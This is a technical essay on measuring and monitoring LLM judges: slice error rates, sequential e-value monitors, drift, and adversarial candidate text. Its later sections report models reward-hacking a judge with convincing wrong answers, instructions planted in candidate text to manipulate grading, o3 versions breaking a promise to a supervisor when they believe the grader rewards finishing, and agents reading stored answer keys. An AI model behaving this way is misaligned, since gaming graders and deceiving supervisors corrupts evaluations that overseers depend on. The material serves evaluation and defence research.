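Evaluators should choose the slices before looking at the errors, because some slices will look bad by chance. Suppose a judge has a true error rate of 10% in every slice, and experts label 20 outputs in each of 50 slices. On average, about two slices will show an error rate of 25% or more, and the chance that at least one does is 89%. An evaluator who searched the results for the worst slice would probably mistake chance variation for a weakness in the judge.

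Searching is still worthwhile, because nobody can list every way a judge might fail. An expert reading through the errors may notice, for example, that several involve leases. The evaluator should then write a rule that identifies such outputs without using the labels, label a fresh random sample of outputs that meet it, and estimate the error rate from those new labels alone. If the pattern was a coincidence, the rate in the fresh sample will usually fall back towards 10%.

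In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the human labeling this search requires. Their software groups errors that seem to share a cause, and a person checks whether selected examples belong together. On several known slices in a toxic-comment task, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the slice-membership labels. Evaluators can't calculate an error rate from a group that contains only errors, so they still need a fresh sample that includes the slice's correct verdicts.

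### What separate bounds cost

If a judge makes no errors on 59 labeled outputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%, but only for the pool as a whole. Showing the same for each of ten slices takes 590 labels, and each bound still has its own 5% chance of being wrong. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 99.5% confidence, which takes 104 error-free labels per slice, or 1,040 in all.

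These figures are minimums, because each error raises the number of labels needed. A judge with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of making no errors on 59 labels. For rare slices, sampling directly from the slice also takes far fewer labels than random sampling. If a slice holds 5% of the outputs, the evaluator would have to label about 1,180 random outputs to get 59 from it.

Dividing outputs by several properties at once leaves even fewer labels in each slice. Ameur and colleagues simulated agent records divided by length, type of task and use of tools, which gave 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 slices. They counted a slice as usable if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels, the usable slices covered 21% of the outputs being graded, and with 4,800 labels they covered 80%.

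An evaluator who wants only the overall accuracy of a candidate system doesn't need these slices. When Ameur and colleagues corrected the judge separately in each of the 48 slices, the average error in the estimated accuracy was 19 percentage points with 600 labels and 8 points with 4,800. Labelling a random 12% of the new outputs and using them to correct the judge's average, much as PPI++ does, reduced the error to about 2 points. The two approaches used different numbers of labels, so the comparison doesn't show which needs fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. An evaluator does need slices to find where the judge fails, or to decide where people can rely on its individual verdicts.

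If a slice has no usable labels, the evaluator can report a range for the system's accuracy, just as they can when the judge declines to grade some outputs. In one simulated example, such slices held 20% of the outputs. The range was 44.5% to 64.5%, and the true accuracy was 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates on short records to all the outputs gave 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

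### Merging slices and borrowing strength

The simplest way to reduce the number of labels needed is to use fewer slices. Merging ten slices into three cuts the minimum from 590 labels to 177. The evaluator needs a reason to expect similar errors within each merged slice, for example because its topics rely on the same body of rules. If the evaluator merges slices only because they are small, the average can again hide a failure in one of them.

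A hierarchical model is a compromise between separate and pooled estimates. It estimates each slice from its own labels and from the other slices, and relies more on the others when the slice has few labels of its own. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses such a model to correct scores on different rubrics. Each rubric $r$ has an intercept $\alpha_r$ and a slope $\beta_r$ relating the judge's scores to human ones, and the model treats them as draws from distributions shared by all rubrics:

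$$\alpha_r \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_\alpha, \tau_\alpha^2), \qquad \beta_r \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_\beta, \tau_\beta^2).$$

Five labelled examples give almost no information about one rubric's slope, but the other rubrics narrow down the plausible values. The paper also suggests treating a slope that is probably below about 0.3 as a warning sign that the judge's scores barely track human scores on that rubric. In that case, the evaluator should fix the prompt instead of correcting the scores.

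Borrowing strength from other slices works badly for a slice that is unlike them. Suppose other slices suggest an error rate of 10%, and a hierarchical model gives that evidence the weight of 20 labels containing 2 errors. If experts then find 5 errors among 10 labels in a new slice, the slice's own error rate is 50%, but the combined estimate is only (2 + 5)/(20 + 10), or 23%. With 50 errors among 100 labels, the combined estimate would be 43%. The fewer labels a slice has, the more the model underestimates an unusually high error rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) makes the general point that pulling estimates towards each other improves their average accuracy but can make the confidence interval for any single one unreliable. An evaluator can use a hierarchical model to decide which slices to examine next, but should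 use a slice's own labels to declare it safe.

### Many slices and many looks

Testing many slices also produces false alarms. If each of ten healthy slices has a 5% chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction splits the permitted 5% risk equally among the slices, as with the pairs of search thresholds, so each slice gets 0.5%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, even if errors in different slices are related.

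Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help if the labels within a slice are less independent than they look. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories, where tasks from the same repository tended to have similar results. Treating all 400 tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of runs, even with the correction. Treating each repository as a unit reduced this to 3.5%. Outputs from the same document, user or conversation can cause the same problem when an evaluator measures a judge's errors.

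Monitoring means checking the same slice repeatedly, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who recalculates it after each new output, and responds as soon as the result looks alarming, has many chances to be misled. In 200 simulated streams of 3,000 outputs each, ordinary intervals recalculated after every output contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of streams. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

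### E-values

Methods of this kind often use e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings from a bet. To test whether a judge's error rate in a slice is at most 10%, the evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each expert label that the judge will turn out to be wrong. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the judge is wrong about output $i$ and 0 if it is right. Each label multiplies the stake by

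$$e_i = 1 + \lambda\,(x_i - 0.10),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 2$, an error multiplies the stake by 2.8 and a correct verdict multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate really is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. If the rate is lower, it loses money. A large profit is therefore evidence that the rate is above 10%.

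The product of the factors up to label $n$ is the current stake, $W_n$. A result known as Ville's inequality limits how often it can grow large by luck. If the error rate is at most 10%, then

$$P(W_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha.$$

The evaluator can check the stake after every label and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Five errors in ten labels would bring the stake to 2.8⁵ × 0.8⁵, or about 56.

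With ten slices, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 20 to 200. If monitoring starts when a slice's error rate is already 50%, the stake reaches 200 after about 14 labels on average. In the pooled data, where the error rate is 12%, the stake would take more than 1,400 labels to reach 20, even with the best choice of $\lambda$.

A fixed bet works badly if the judge performs well at first. After 100 labels with ten errors, the stake would be below 0.0001, and gains from a later failure would first have to make up those losses. Practical versions therefore use earlier results to choose each bet, and bet little while nothing seems wrong. The guarantee still holds, provided each bet is chosen without using the label it is about.

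### A monitor with separate evidence for each slice

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses e-values to detect when a candidate system's answers get worse. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a more expensive one scores a random sample. The method uses the sample to correct the cheap judge's scores, as in prediction-powered inference. It keeps a separate e-value for each combination of topic and criterion, testing whether the average score there has fallen more than 0.05 below its earlier level, on a scale from 0 to 1.

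Li tested this on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers with six topics and five criteria, which gives 30 slices. The permitted false-alarm risk was 10%, so the threshold was 30/0.1 = 300. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the cheap judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro the expensive one. Each simulated stream had 1,200 answers. After answer 300, the creative-writing answers became less helpful, but only in ways the cheap judge did not detect. The table gives the share of 60 runs in which the monitor missed the decline. The pooled version tracked each criterion across all topics together.

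| Decline | Answers sampled for the expensive judge | Missed by pooled version | Missed by separate slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 100% | 98% |
| Mild | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 100% | 27% |
| Severe | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Severe | 30% | 58% | 5% |

The pooled version never detected the mild decline at any of the three sampling rates. Separate slices usually detected it at the highest rate, for 43% of the cost of running the expensive judge on every answer. However, their median delay was about 585 answers after the change, compared with 327 when the expensive judge scored everything.

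Li also tried raising the sampling rate in a slice as evidence of a decline accumulated. This missed 53% of mild declines at 28% of the full cost, about the same trade-off as a fixed 20% sample, which missed 50% at 33%. Using the cheap judge's scores to choose which answers to sample worked worse. One such rule sampled most of the stream, and another never triggered because the cheap judge's scores were too high.

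The monitor's success on creative writing doesn't carry over to every slice. In a further test at the 30% rate, it detected most declines in correctness outside mathematics, but almost none in complexity and none in mathematics. It detected at most a quarter of the declines in verbosity, where the cheap judge's scores added little information because their correlation with the expensive judge's was only 0.23. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that quality in a slice hasn't declined, unless the evaluator has tested whether the monitor can detect a decline there. The declines in this test were also artificial, since the mild one drew on 21 answers and the severe one repeated a single answer.

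Li's monitor treats the expensive judge as correct, so it measures a decline in the candidate system, not the judge's errors against experts. A change in the expensive judge may cause a false alarm, so Li also has that judge re-score a fixed set of human-labelled answers. To track a judge's errors by slice, an evaluator could use the same method with experts in place of the expensive judge. But a 30% sample of 1,200 answers would require 360 expert labels, and a sample of that size still missed more than a quarter of the mild declines.

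### A weekly sample in production

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly check at Netflix. A language model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and LLM judges decide which explanations are good enough to show. During the company's experiments, the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people reviewed about 300.

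The team divides the weekly sample into explanations that were accepted at once, accepted after revision, or dropped. The sample includes extra explanations for new titles, which are the most likely to contain something unfamiliar to the judges. The team keeps the same design each week so that results can be compared across weeks. At least three people rate every explanation, and the majority verdict becomes the reference label.

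The team then calculates measures such as specificity for the judge and for each rater against the majority. An alert follows if the judge's result on any measure $M$ fails the condition

$$M(\text{judge}) \ge \text{mean}(M(\text{raters})) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(\text{raters})).$$

The check covers the full sample and new titles separately. No alert occurred during a five-week test with tens of millions of viewers.

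That result offers limited reassurance because the rule becomes more tolerant when raters disagree. If three raters have specificities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the judge passes with a specificity of 0.65 or higher. This tolerance avoids faulting the judge when a week's material is hard, but it also makes an alert least likely when unfamiliar material confuses the raters. A standard deviation from three raters is also only a rough estimate.

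Reading the explanations revealed problems that the measures had missed, some of them concentrated in particular genres. For example, an explanation might compare two stand-up comedy specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural settings. When a problem like this recurs, the team revises the guidelines for both the raters and the judges.

A weekly random sample of 300 outputs is enough to monitor a moderately small slice if the evaluator has defined it. A slice with 5% of the outputs would receive about 15 labels. If its error rate rose from 10% to 50%, the expected number of errors in the slice would rise from 1.5 to 7.5. The pooled count would rise from 30 to 36, and an increase of 6 is about the size of an ordinary weekly fluctuation. For a slice with 0.5% of the outputs, collecting 15 labels would take ten weeks, so the evaluator would need to sample from it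 more heavily.

### When the cases change and the judge does not

Distribution shift can also begin while a judge is in use. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call the resulting loss of agreement "judge drift", although the change is in the mix of outputs. They used a judge built on GPT-5.4-nano to score streams of 500 turns from shopping-chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and unsuitable personalisation. A stronger model periodically improved the judge's rubric using human scores for earlier turns.

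The judge had scheduled updates at turns 163 and 265, and the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214, so the same judge version graded the turns just before and just after the change. In one set of streams, the judge's median error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points on a five-point scale. Before the change, the updated rubric had been 58% more accurate than the original prompt. Immediately afterwards it was 12% less accurate, probably because the updates had fitted it too closely to the earlier cases, though the experiment doesn't establish this. After further updates, the rubric was again more accurate than the original prompt, by 25% over the last part of the stream.

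Updating the rubric when recent errors became too large worked better than updating it on the fixed schedule, with an error of 0.47 over the whole stream compared with 0.53. But the judge received a human score immediately after every turn, which few real services could provide, and all the conversations came from one benchmark.

Slice-level error rates help an evaluator see why agreement has fallen. If slice $s$ holds a share $w_s$ of the outputs and the judge's error rate there is $r_s$, the pooled error rate is

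$$r = \sum_s w_s r_s.$$

Suppose a judge is wrong on 5% of familiar outputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If the share of unfamiliar outputs grows from 5% to 30%, the overall error rate rises from 6.75% to 15.5%, even though the rate for each kind stays the same. The evaluator can predict this rise from the new shares, without labeling more outputs, and send the unfamiliar outputs to experts. If the error rate in a fresh sample is higher than predicted, the judge has become less accurate on at least one kind of output, and the evaluator has to find out which.

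This calculation works only for kinds of output that the evaluator has already defined and labelled. A new kind has no known error rate, and a program that sorts outputs by topic may put it in the most similar existing category. The evaluator may notice new kinds by keeping a separate category for outputs that fit nowhere else and having experts label some of them whenever that category grows.

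## Candidate text written or trained to mislead the judge

Outputs can also change because a person or a training process selects the ones that the judge scores highly. Candidate text is adversarial if this selection shapes it, even if nobody intends to deceive the judge. For example, a developer who generates sixteen answers to a question and keeps the one the judge scores highest is selecting partly for quality and partly for the judge's mistakes.

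An unfamiliar subject can make a judge too lenient or too harsh, but selecting answers for high scores favours only one of these errors, the acceptance of wrong answers. If an evaluator fixes a judge's weakness for long answers, the same selection will start to favour answers that exploit some other weakness.

### What adversarial text looks like

Some candidate text contains instructions telling the judge how to grade. An LLM judge reads its own instructions and the candidate text as one sequence of words, so it may obey them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 manipulation methods, including several of this kind, on deliberately poor translations, summaries, programs and other answers. No family of judge models resisted all of them, and models built for reasoning had no consistent advantage. The wording of the judge's own prompt made a large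 difference.

Other text gains credit through surface features that add no substance. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive wording to solutions of mathematics problems. All four judge models it reports on were vulnerable. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but one rhetorical technique still raised the scores it gave on five of six benchmarks.

Training or repeated revision against a judge can produce wrong answers that the judge accepts but that look like ordinary mistakes, with no visible sign of manipulation. A filter for suspicious wording would miss them.

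### Why an earlier check fails

The judge from the 200-answer example had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. When it graded a new system that was right 54.5% of the time, it accepted 70% of the answers, and the Rogan-Gladen correction recovered the true figure. Suppose the developer now trains that system to score better with the judge. Its accuracy stays the same, but its wrong answers become more convincing, and the judge's specificity falls to 0.30. The accepted share becomes

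$$0.545 \times 0.95 + 0.455 \times 0.70 \approx 0.836.$$

An evaluator who still uses the old error rates would estimate the system's accuracy as

$$\frac{0.836 + 0.60 - 1}{0.55} \approx 0.79.$$

The raw score has risen by 14 points and the corrected score by 25, although the system is no better.

The evaluator couldn't detect this from the calibration set, because the judge still agrees with the experts on 88% of those 200 answers. The accepted share isn't suspicious either, since the judge also accepted 84% of the original system's answers. A confidence threshold set on the old answers loses its guarantee for the same reason.

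### Near-chance accuracy on attacks against chatbots

Safety researchers measure how well a chatbot resists misuse by sending it harmful requests, often altered to get past its safeguards. An LLM judge decides whether each response is harmful, and the researchers report the share of requests for which an attack succeeded. A judge that marks harmless responses as harmful makes attacks look more successful than they are.

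*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against human labels. The team tried five attack methods on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), where 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated whether the chatbot had complied, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked in practice.

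The labellers considered only 1,437 of these responses (22%) harmful, so more than three quarters of the screening judge's positive verdicts in the sample were wrong. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts and distribution of ratings fit the 22% figure.

The team then tested four other safety judges on 2,746 of the responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of attack and model. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the judges did only slightly better on average. Their accuracy depended on the attack, the chatbot and the type of harm, and on how these combined. On responses to unaltered requests, for example, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. So a judge's accuracy on one attack or chatbot was a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

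Changing the threshold for a "harmful" verdict didn't help. On Llama's responses, the JailJudge model's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so its scores separated harmful responses from harmless ones poorly or not at all, whatever the threshold. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help much either. On several types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

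These errors can change which attack looks best. One method varies a request up to 10,000 times and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flagged only 1 harmless response in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless responses would produce ten false alarms on average, and almost certainly at least one. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. That correction is rough, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to have at least one harmful response than a request with only one flagged. The team therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting an attack as successful. Optimising the attacks further didn't consistently make responses more harmful, according to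 the labellers.

The near-chance figures apply only to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Plain refusals are easy to recognise, so the judges would probably do much better on all responses together. The sample also leaves out harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so it can't show the judges' overall sensitivity. All four were specialised safety judges, and the study didn't test current general-purpose models. But flagged responses determine a reported success rate, so accuracy on them matters most for comparing attacks.

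The team released two datasets. *ReliableBench* keeps the 41 types of request that the judges handled best, on which their average accuracy was 70%. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the requests using the same labels it used to measure accuracy. *JudgeStressTest* contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. These responses are mostly hard for other judges too. One judge with 59% accuracy on the balanced set was right on only 30% of the responses that the other three had all misjudged.

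### Training a model against its judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied the effect of using a judge's verdicts as a training reward. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote several answers to each school mathematics question and then judged them without a reference answer. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. A separate program checked the final answers against a key that the judge never saw.

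| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The first two rows are averages over three runs, and the last two come from the run with the mildest effect. As in the worked example, sensitivity held steady while specificity fell sharply. To check that the answers had changed and not the judge, Zhou also had the original judge grade answers from before and after training on a subset of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

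Accuracy was low because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning, which left room for errors. That room limits how far a judge can overstate accuracy. With the earlier symbols, the overstatement is

$$p-\theta = (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp})-\theta(1-\text{Se}) \le 1-\theta.$$

A judge can overstate the accuracy of a system that is right 20% of the time by at most 80 points, and Zhou observed an overstatement of 74. When the model could reason first, it was right 84% of the time, and the judge overstated its accuracy by 9 points. The model was 89% truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and training produced no overstatement there.

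Exploitation didn't always occur, even where there was plenty of room for it. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B. The acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, without a significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. As a further control, Zhou rewarded Qwen for matching the answer key instead of for earning the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's score and the truth hardly changed, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation.

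The errors also fooled judges that were not used in the training. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Zhou then used the whole panel as the reward. After this training, a larger Qwen judge outside the panel accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

#### Open-ended subjects

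Most professional work has no answer key, so developers often train models against a judge that applies a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular checkpoints, three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses as reference judges. The team looked at rubric items that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted how many of them all three reference judges rejected.

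With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. A stronger judge reduced the problem but did not remove it. The reference judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but they are also models and may miss the training judge's errors when they make the same ones.

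Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. When the reference judges used the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalised faults. The trained model gave more complete answers, but they were longer and contained more false claims.

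#### When exploitation begins

An early check during training can also miss exploitation that starts later. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus for a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, so they could track the score with and without it. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. A single check at step 200 would have missed three of the six.

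Exploitation tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers, because training for quality then reinforced the feature too. In the remaining two settings, the model didn't exploit the bias, possibly because it rarely produced the feature. When the model did exploit the bias, this could cancel the benefit of training. On a medical benchmark, the original model scored 42.8, a model trained without a bonus for self-praise scored 47.4, and one trained with the bonus scored 36.1.

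### Which weakness gets exploited

Training can reinforce a wrong answer only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined these two conditions to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model would exploit first. Let $q_f$ be the share of the model's responses that show pattern $f$ before training, and $a_f$ the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With $N$ responses per training step, the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses is

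$$N\,q_f\,a_f.$$

Suppose each training step has 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted 50% of the time earns about 5. The model should learn to exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge is more likely to accept the first when it appears.

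The team trained a small model on mathematics against seven judges, in 36 main runs. None of the response patterns included a worked answer. The model exploited the judge in 12 runs, and each time the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest expected number of rewards. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified this pattern in only 6 of the 12.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to its safety as a reward. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (0.979) was exploited in all three runs on hard questions, while the other (0.933) was exploited in only one.

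Exploitation never occurred on easy questions, where correct answers already earned most of the reward, or against the most robust judge. It also didn't occur in three control runs in which the team hadn't first taught the model the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses had shown any of these patterns before the teaching. The results support the prediction method, but they don't show how often exploitation would arise without that teaching.

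### Revision that produced no detectable exploitation

A falling quality score isn't enough to show that a system is exploiting its judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert images of tables into web-page code. The same model judged each version without seeing the correct table, and its list of errors went into the prompt for the next version. After seven revisions, Kim scored every version's similarity to the correct table from 0 to 1.

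Average similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.772 for 476 financial tables and didn't change significantly for 272 tables from other documents. Kim also ran a control without the judge's feedback, in which the model received only a general request to improve its last version. On the 99 financial tables completed in both experiments, the decline was the same size. The decline more likely came from the model repeatedly rewriting correct structures than from it learning to please the judge. Telling the model to leave the structure alone unless the image clearly showed a mistake reduced severe losses on the financial tables from 3.6% to 0.8%.

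The judge was still of little use for choosing the best version. It gave both versions the same score in 49% of pairs of different versions of the financial tables and in 38% of pairs in the other set. Some revisions were better than the first version, but no selection rule based on the judge's scores improved on the first version in both sets. The average decline on the financial tables also did not recur in later runs of the unrestricted condition, so its exact size is uncertain. An evaluator who saw only the falling scores would have blamed the judge's feedback and tried to fix the wrong part of the system.

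### Models that try to please the grader

A candidate system might also tailor its text to a judge it was never trained against, if earlier training has taught it to consider what graders want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on two sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

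The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar change. The model's tendency to side with the grader on harmless choices of coding style also grew on average across 14 evaluations. The growth was clear on two of the main coding evaluations, but the evidence was weaker or mixed on two others. The model's behaviour changed comparatively little over training when the documents described conflicts between users, leadership and the law that did not involve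 the grader.

The documents described an automated code grader, and these versions of o3 differ from the released model, so the experiment doesn't show how current systems treat an LLM judge. It still gives evaluators a reason to include outputs from ordinary use, where nothing in the prompt suggests grading. If a system behaves well only when it expects a grade, a test it recognizes as grading would overstate how well it behaves in normal work.

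### Validating a judge for adversarial use

Validating a judge that will face adversarial text requires a separate set of adversarial items. The evaluator can manipulate answers that experts have marked wrong, then have an expert confirm that each is still wrong. The main measure is specificity under manipulation, the share of these manipulated answers that the judge rejects.

Averaging specificity over several manipulations can greatly overstate how well a judge holds up against someone who tries them all. Suppose the judge from the example rejects 24 of 40 wrong answers in their original form. Three kinds of manipulation each cause it to accept a different 6 of those 24, so specificity is 18/40, or 0.45, under each of them and on average. Someone who can try all three on every answer would get 18 more answers accepted, which lowers specificity to 6/40, or 0.15. The evaluator should report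 both figures.

The adversarial items should also stay out of the ordinary calibration set. Adding the 40 answers from one kind of manipulation to the 40 ordinary wrong answers would give a specificity of 42/80, or about 0.53. This figure mixes the judge's specificity on ordinary answers with its specificity on manipulated ones, in a proportion that depends on how many manipulated items the evaluator added. Using it in a correction would bias the estimates for honest systems.

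#### Controls that no honest answer can pass

Some controls don't need expert labels, such as text that contains no answer or answers to an impossible task. Every acceptance is an error by the judge or the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs faults in rubrics before training, cites a recent benchmark that uses adversarial answers to impossible tasks in this way. Rejecting all 59 of 59 such controls shows only that the error rate on that kind of text is probably below 5%, so a training process that makes many thousands of attempts could still produce many wrongly accepted answers.

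*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends planting cases that no system can pass legitimately, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. In Wahi's work on contract review and code quality, some agents had scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, when their true pass rate was 68%. In another case, a program meant to improve a judge's prompt deleted the whole rubric. The judge stopped returning scores, the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 out of 5, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The controls should therefore test the whole grading system, including the software that reads the verdicts. Wahi's test suites had only 9 to 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs.

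#### Checks during training

A second judge that plays no part in training can give an early warning that the model is exploiting the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between their scores suggests exploitation. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is more generous, but it doesn't rule out exploitation, because Zhou's trained answers also fooled judges from other families.

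A small number of fresh expert labels can show whether a rise in the judge's acceptance rate reflects real improvement. In the worked example, the accepted share rose from 70% to 84%. If the system had improved to 79% accuracy, with the judge's error rates unchanged, about 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Accuracy actually stayed at 54.5%, and about 38% of the accepted answers are wrong. In a random sample of 30 accepted answers, experts would find about 3 errors in the first case and 11 in the second. The evaluator should repeat this check throughout training and stop training if the judge's scores keep rising while the experts' scores do not.

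### Comparing defences

A defence should be evaluated by both the manipulation it stops and the honest text it wrongly rejects, since blocking every answer would stop all manipulation. Li and colleagues compared eight defences and found that none was best on all three of protection, accuracy on honest text, and cost. The one that stopped the most manipulation changed how the text was divided into the small units that a model reads, but made the judge much worse at grading honest answers. Asking an LLM whether the text looked manipulated gave a better balance, but required one extra call per answer.

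Even a small false-alarm rate matters when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain manipulation, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of honest answers. It would flag 90 manipulated answers and 495 honest ones. If the system automatically rejected every flagged answer, and the false alarms were unrelated to quality, the judge's sensitivity would fall from 0.95 to about 0.90. The loss could be much greater for some types of answer, such as computer security answers that legitimately quote malicious instructions. Sending flagged answers to an expert avoids these automatic rejections, but 495 of the 585 reviews would be of honest answers.

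Evaluators also need to test a defence against attacks designed to defeat it. Li and colleagues found that standard attacks had limited effect on a commercial judge run by Alibaba, but more heavily optimised text still raised the scores it gave. A defence that has stopped only a fixed list of known attacks may therefore fail against someone who can keep trying.

Detectors of this kind can't be expected to catch a plausible wrong answer that contains no instructions or odd wording. Zhou found that a better defence, for questions with a definite answer, is to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. On 128 questions, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. In a version where the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate's answer, it still accepted about 97% of correct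 answers.

This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. On programming tasks, writing its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, since most of its solutions were wrong. In a subject where the judge can't reliably solve the problems, it would need an expert's reference answer in place of its own.

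## What changes when the judge model is replaced

Replacing the model behind a judge can also change its verdicts on the same candidate text. A provider may retire the old model, or an evaluator may switch to a newer one in the hope of better grading. Evaluators set corrections and confidence thresholds by comparing one version's verdicts with expert labels on a calibration set, so these may be wrong for the next version.

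### Where a change can come from

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can keep the same files indefinitely. A hosted model's name, however, may be an alias, which lets the provider change the weights or the software that runs them without announcing it. The provider can also withdraw the model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, describes losing access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through a study of essay grading.

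A small edit to the prompt can reduce a judge's accuracy as much as replacing the model. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had already marked every paper, and their totals differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. A short preamble asking for harsh grading raised the average error to 8 points or more for 14 of 17 open-weight models. Three of them gave almost no marks. Most of the increase came from two sentences about withholding credit, one of which began "Never give partial credit". Commercial models also became stricter, but less so. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 points to 4.43.

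On a second exam, the same preamble made ten of the open-weight models worse and seven better. The seven had been marking too generously, so the harsher instructions happened to cancel part of their error.

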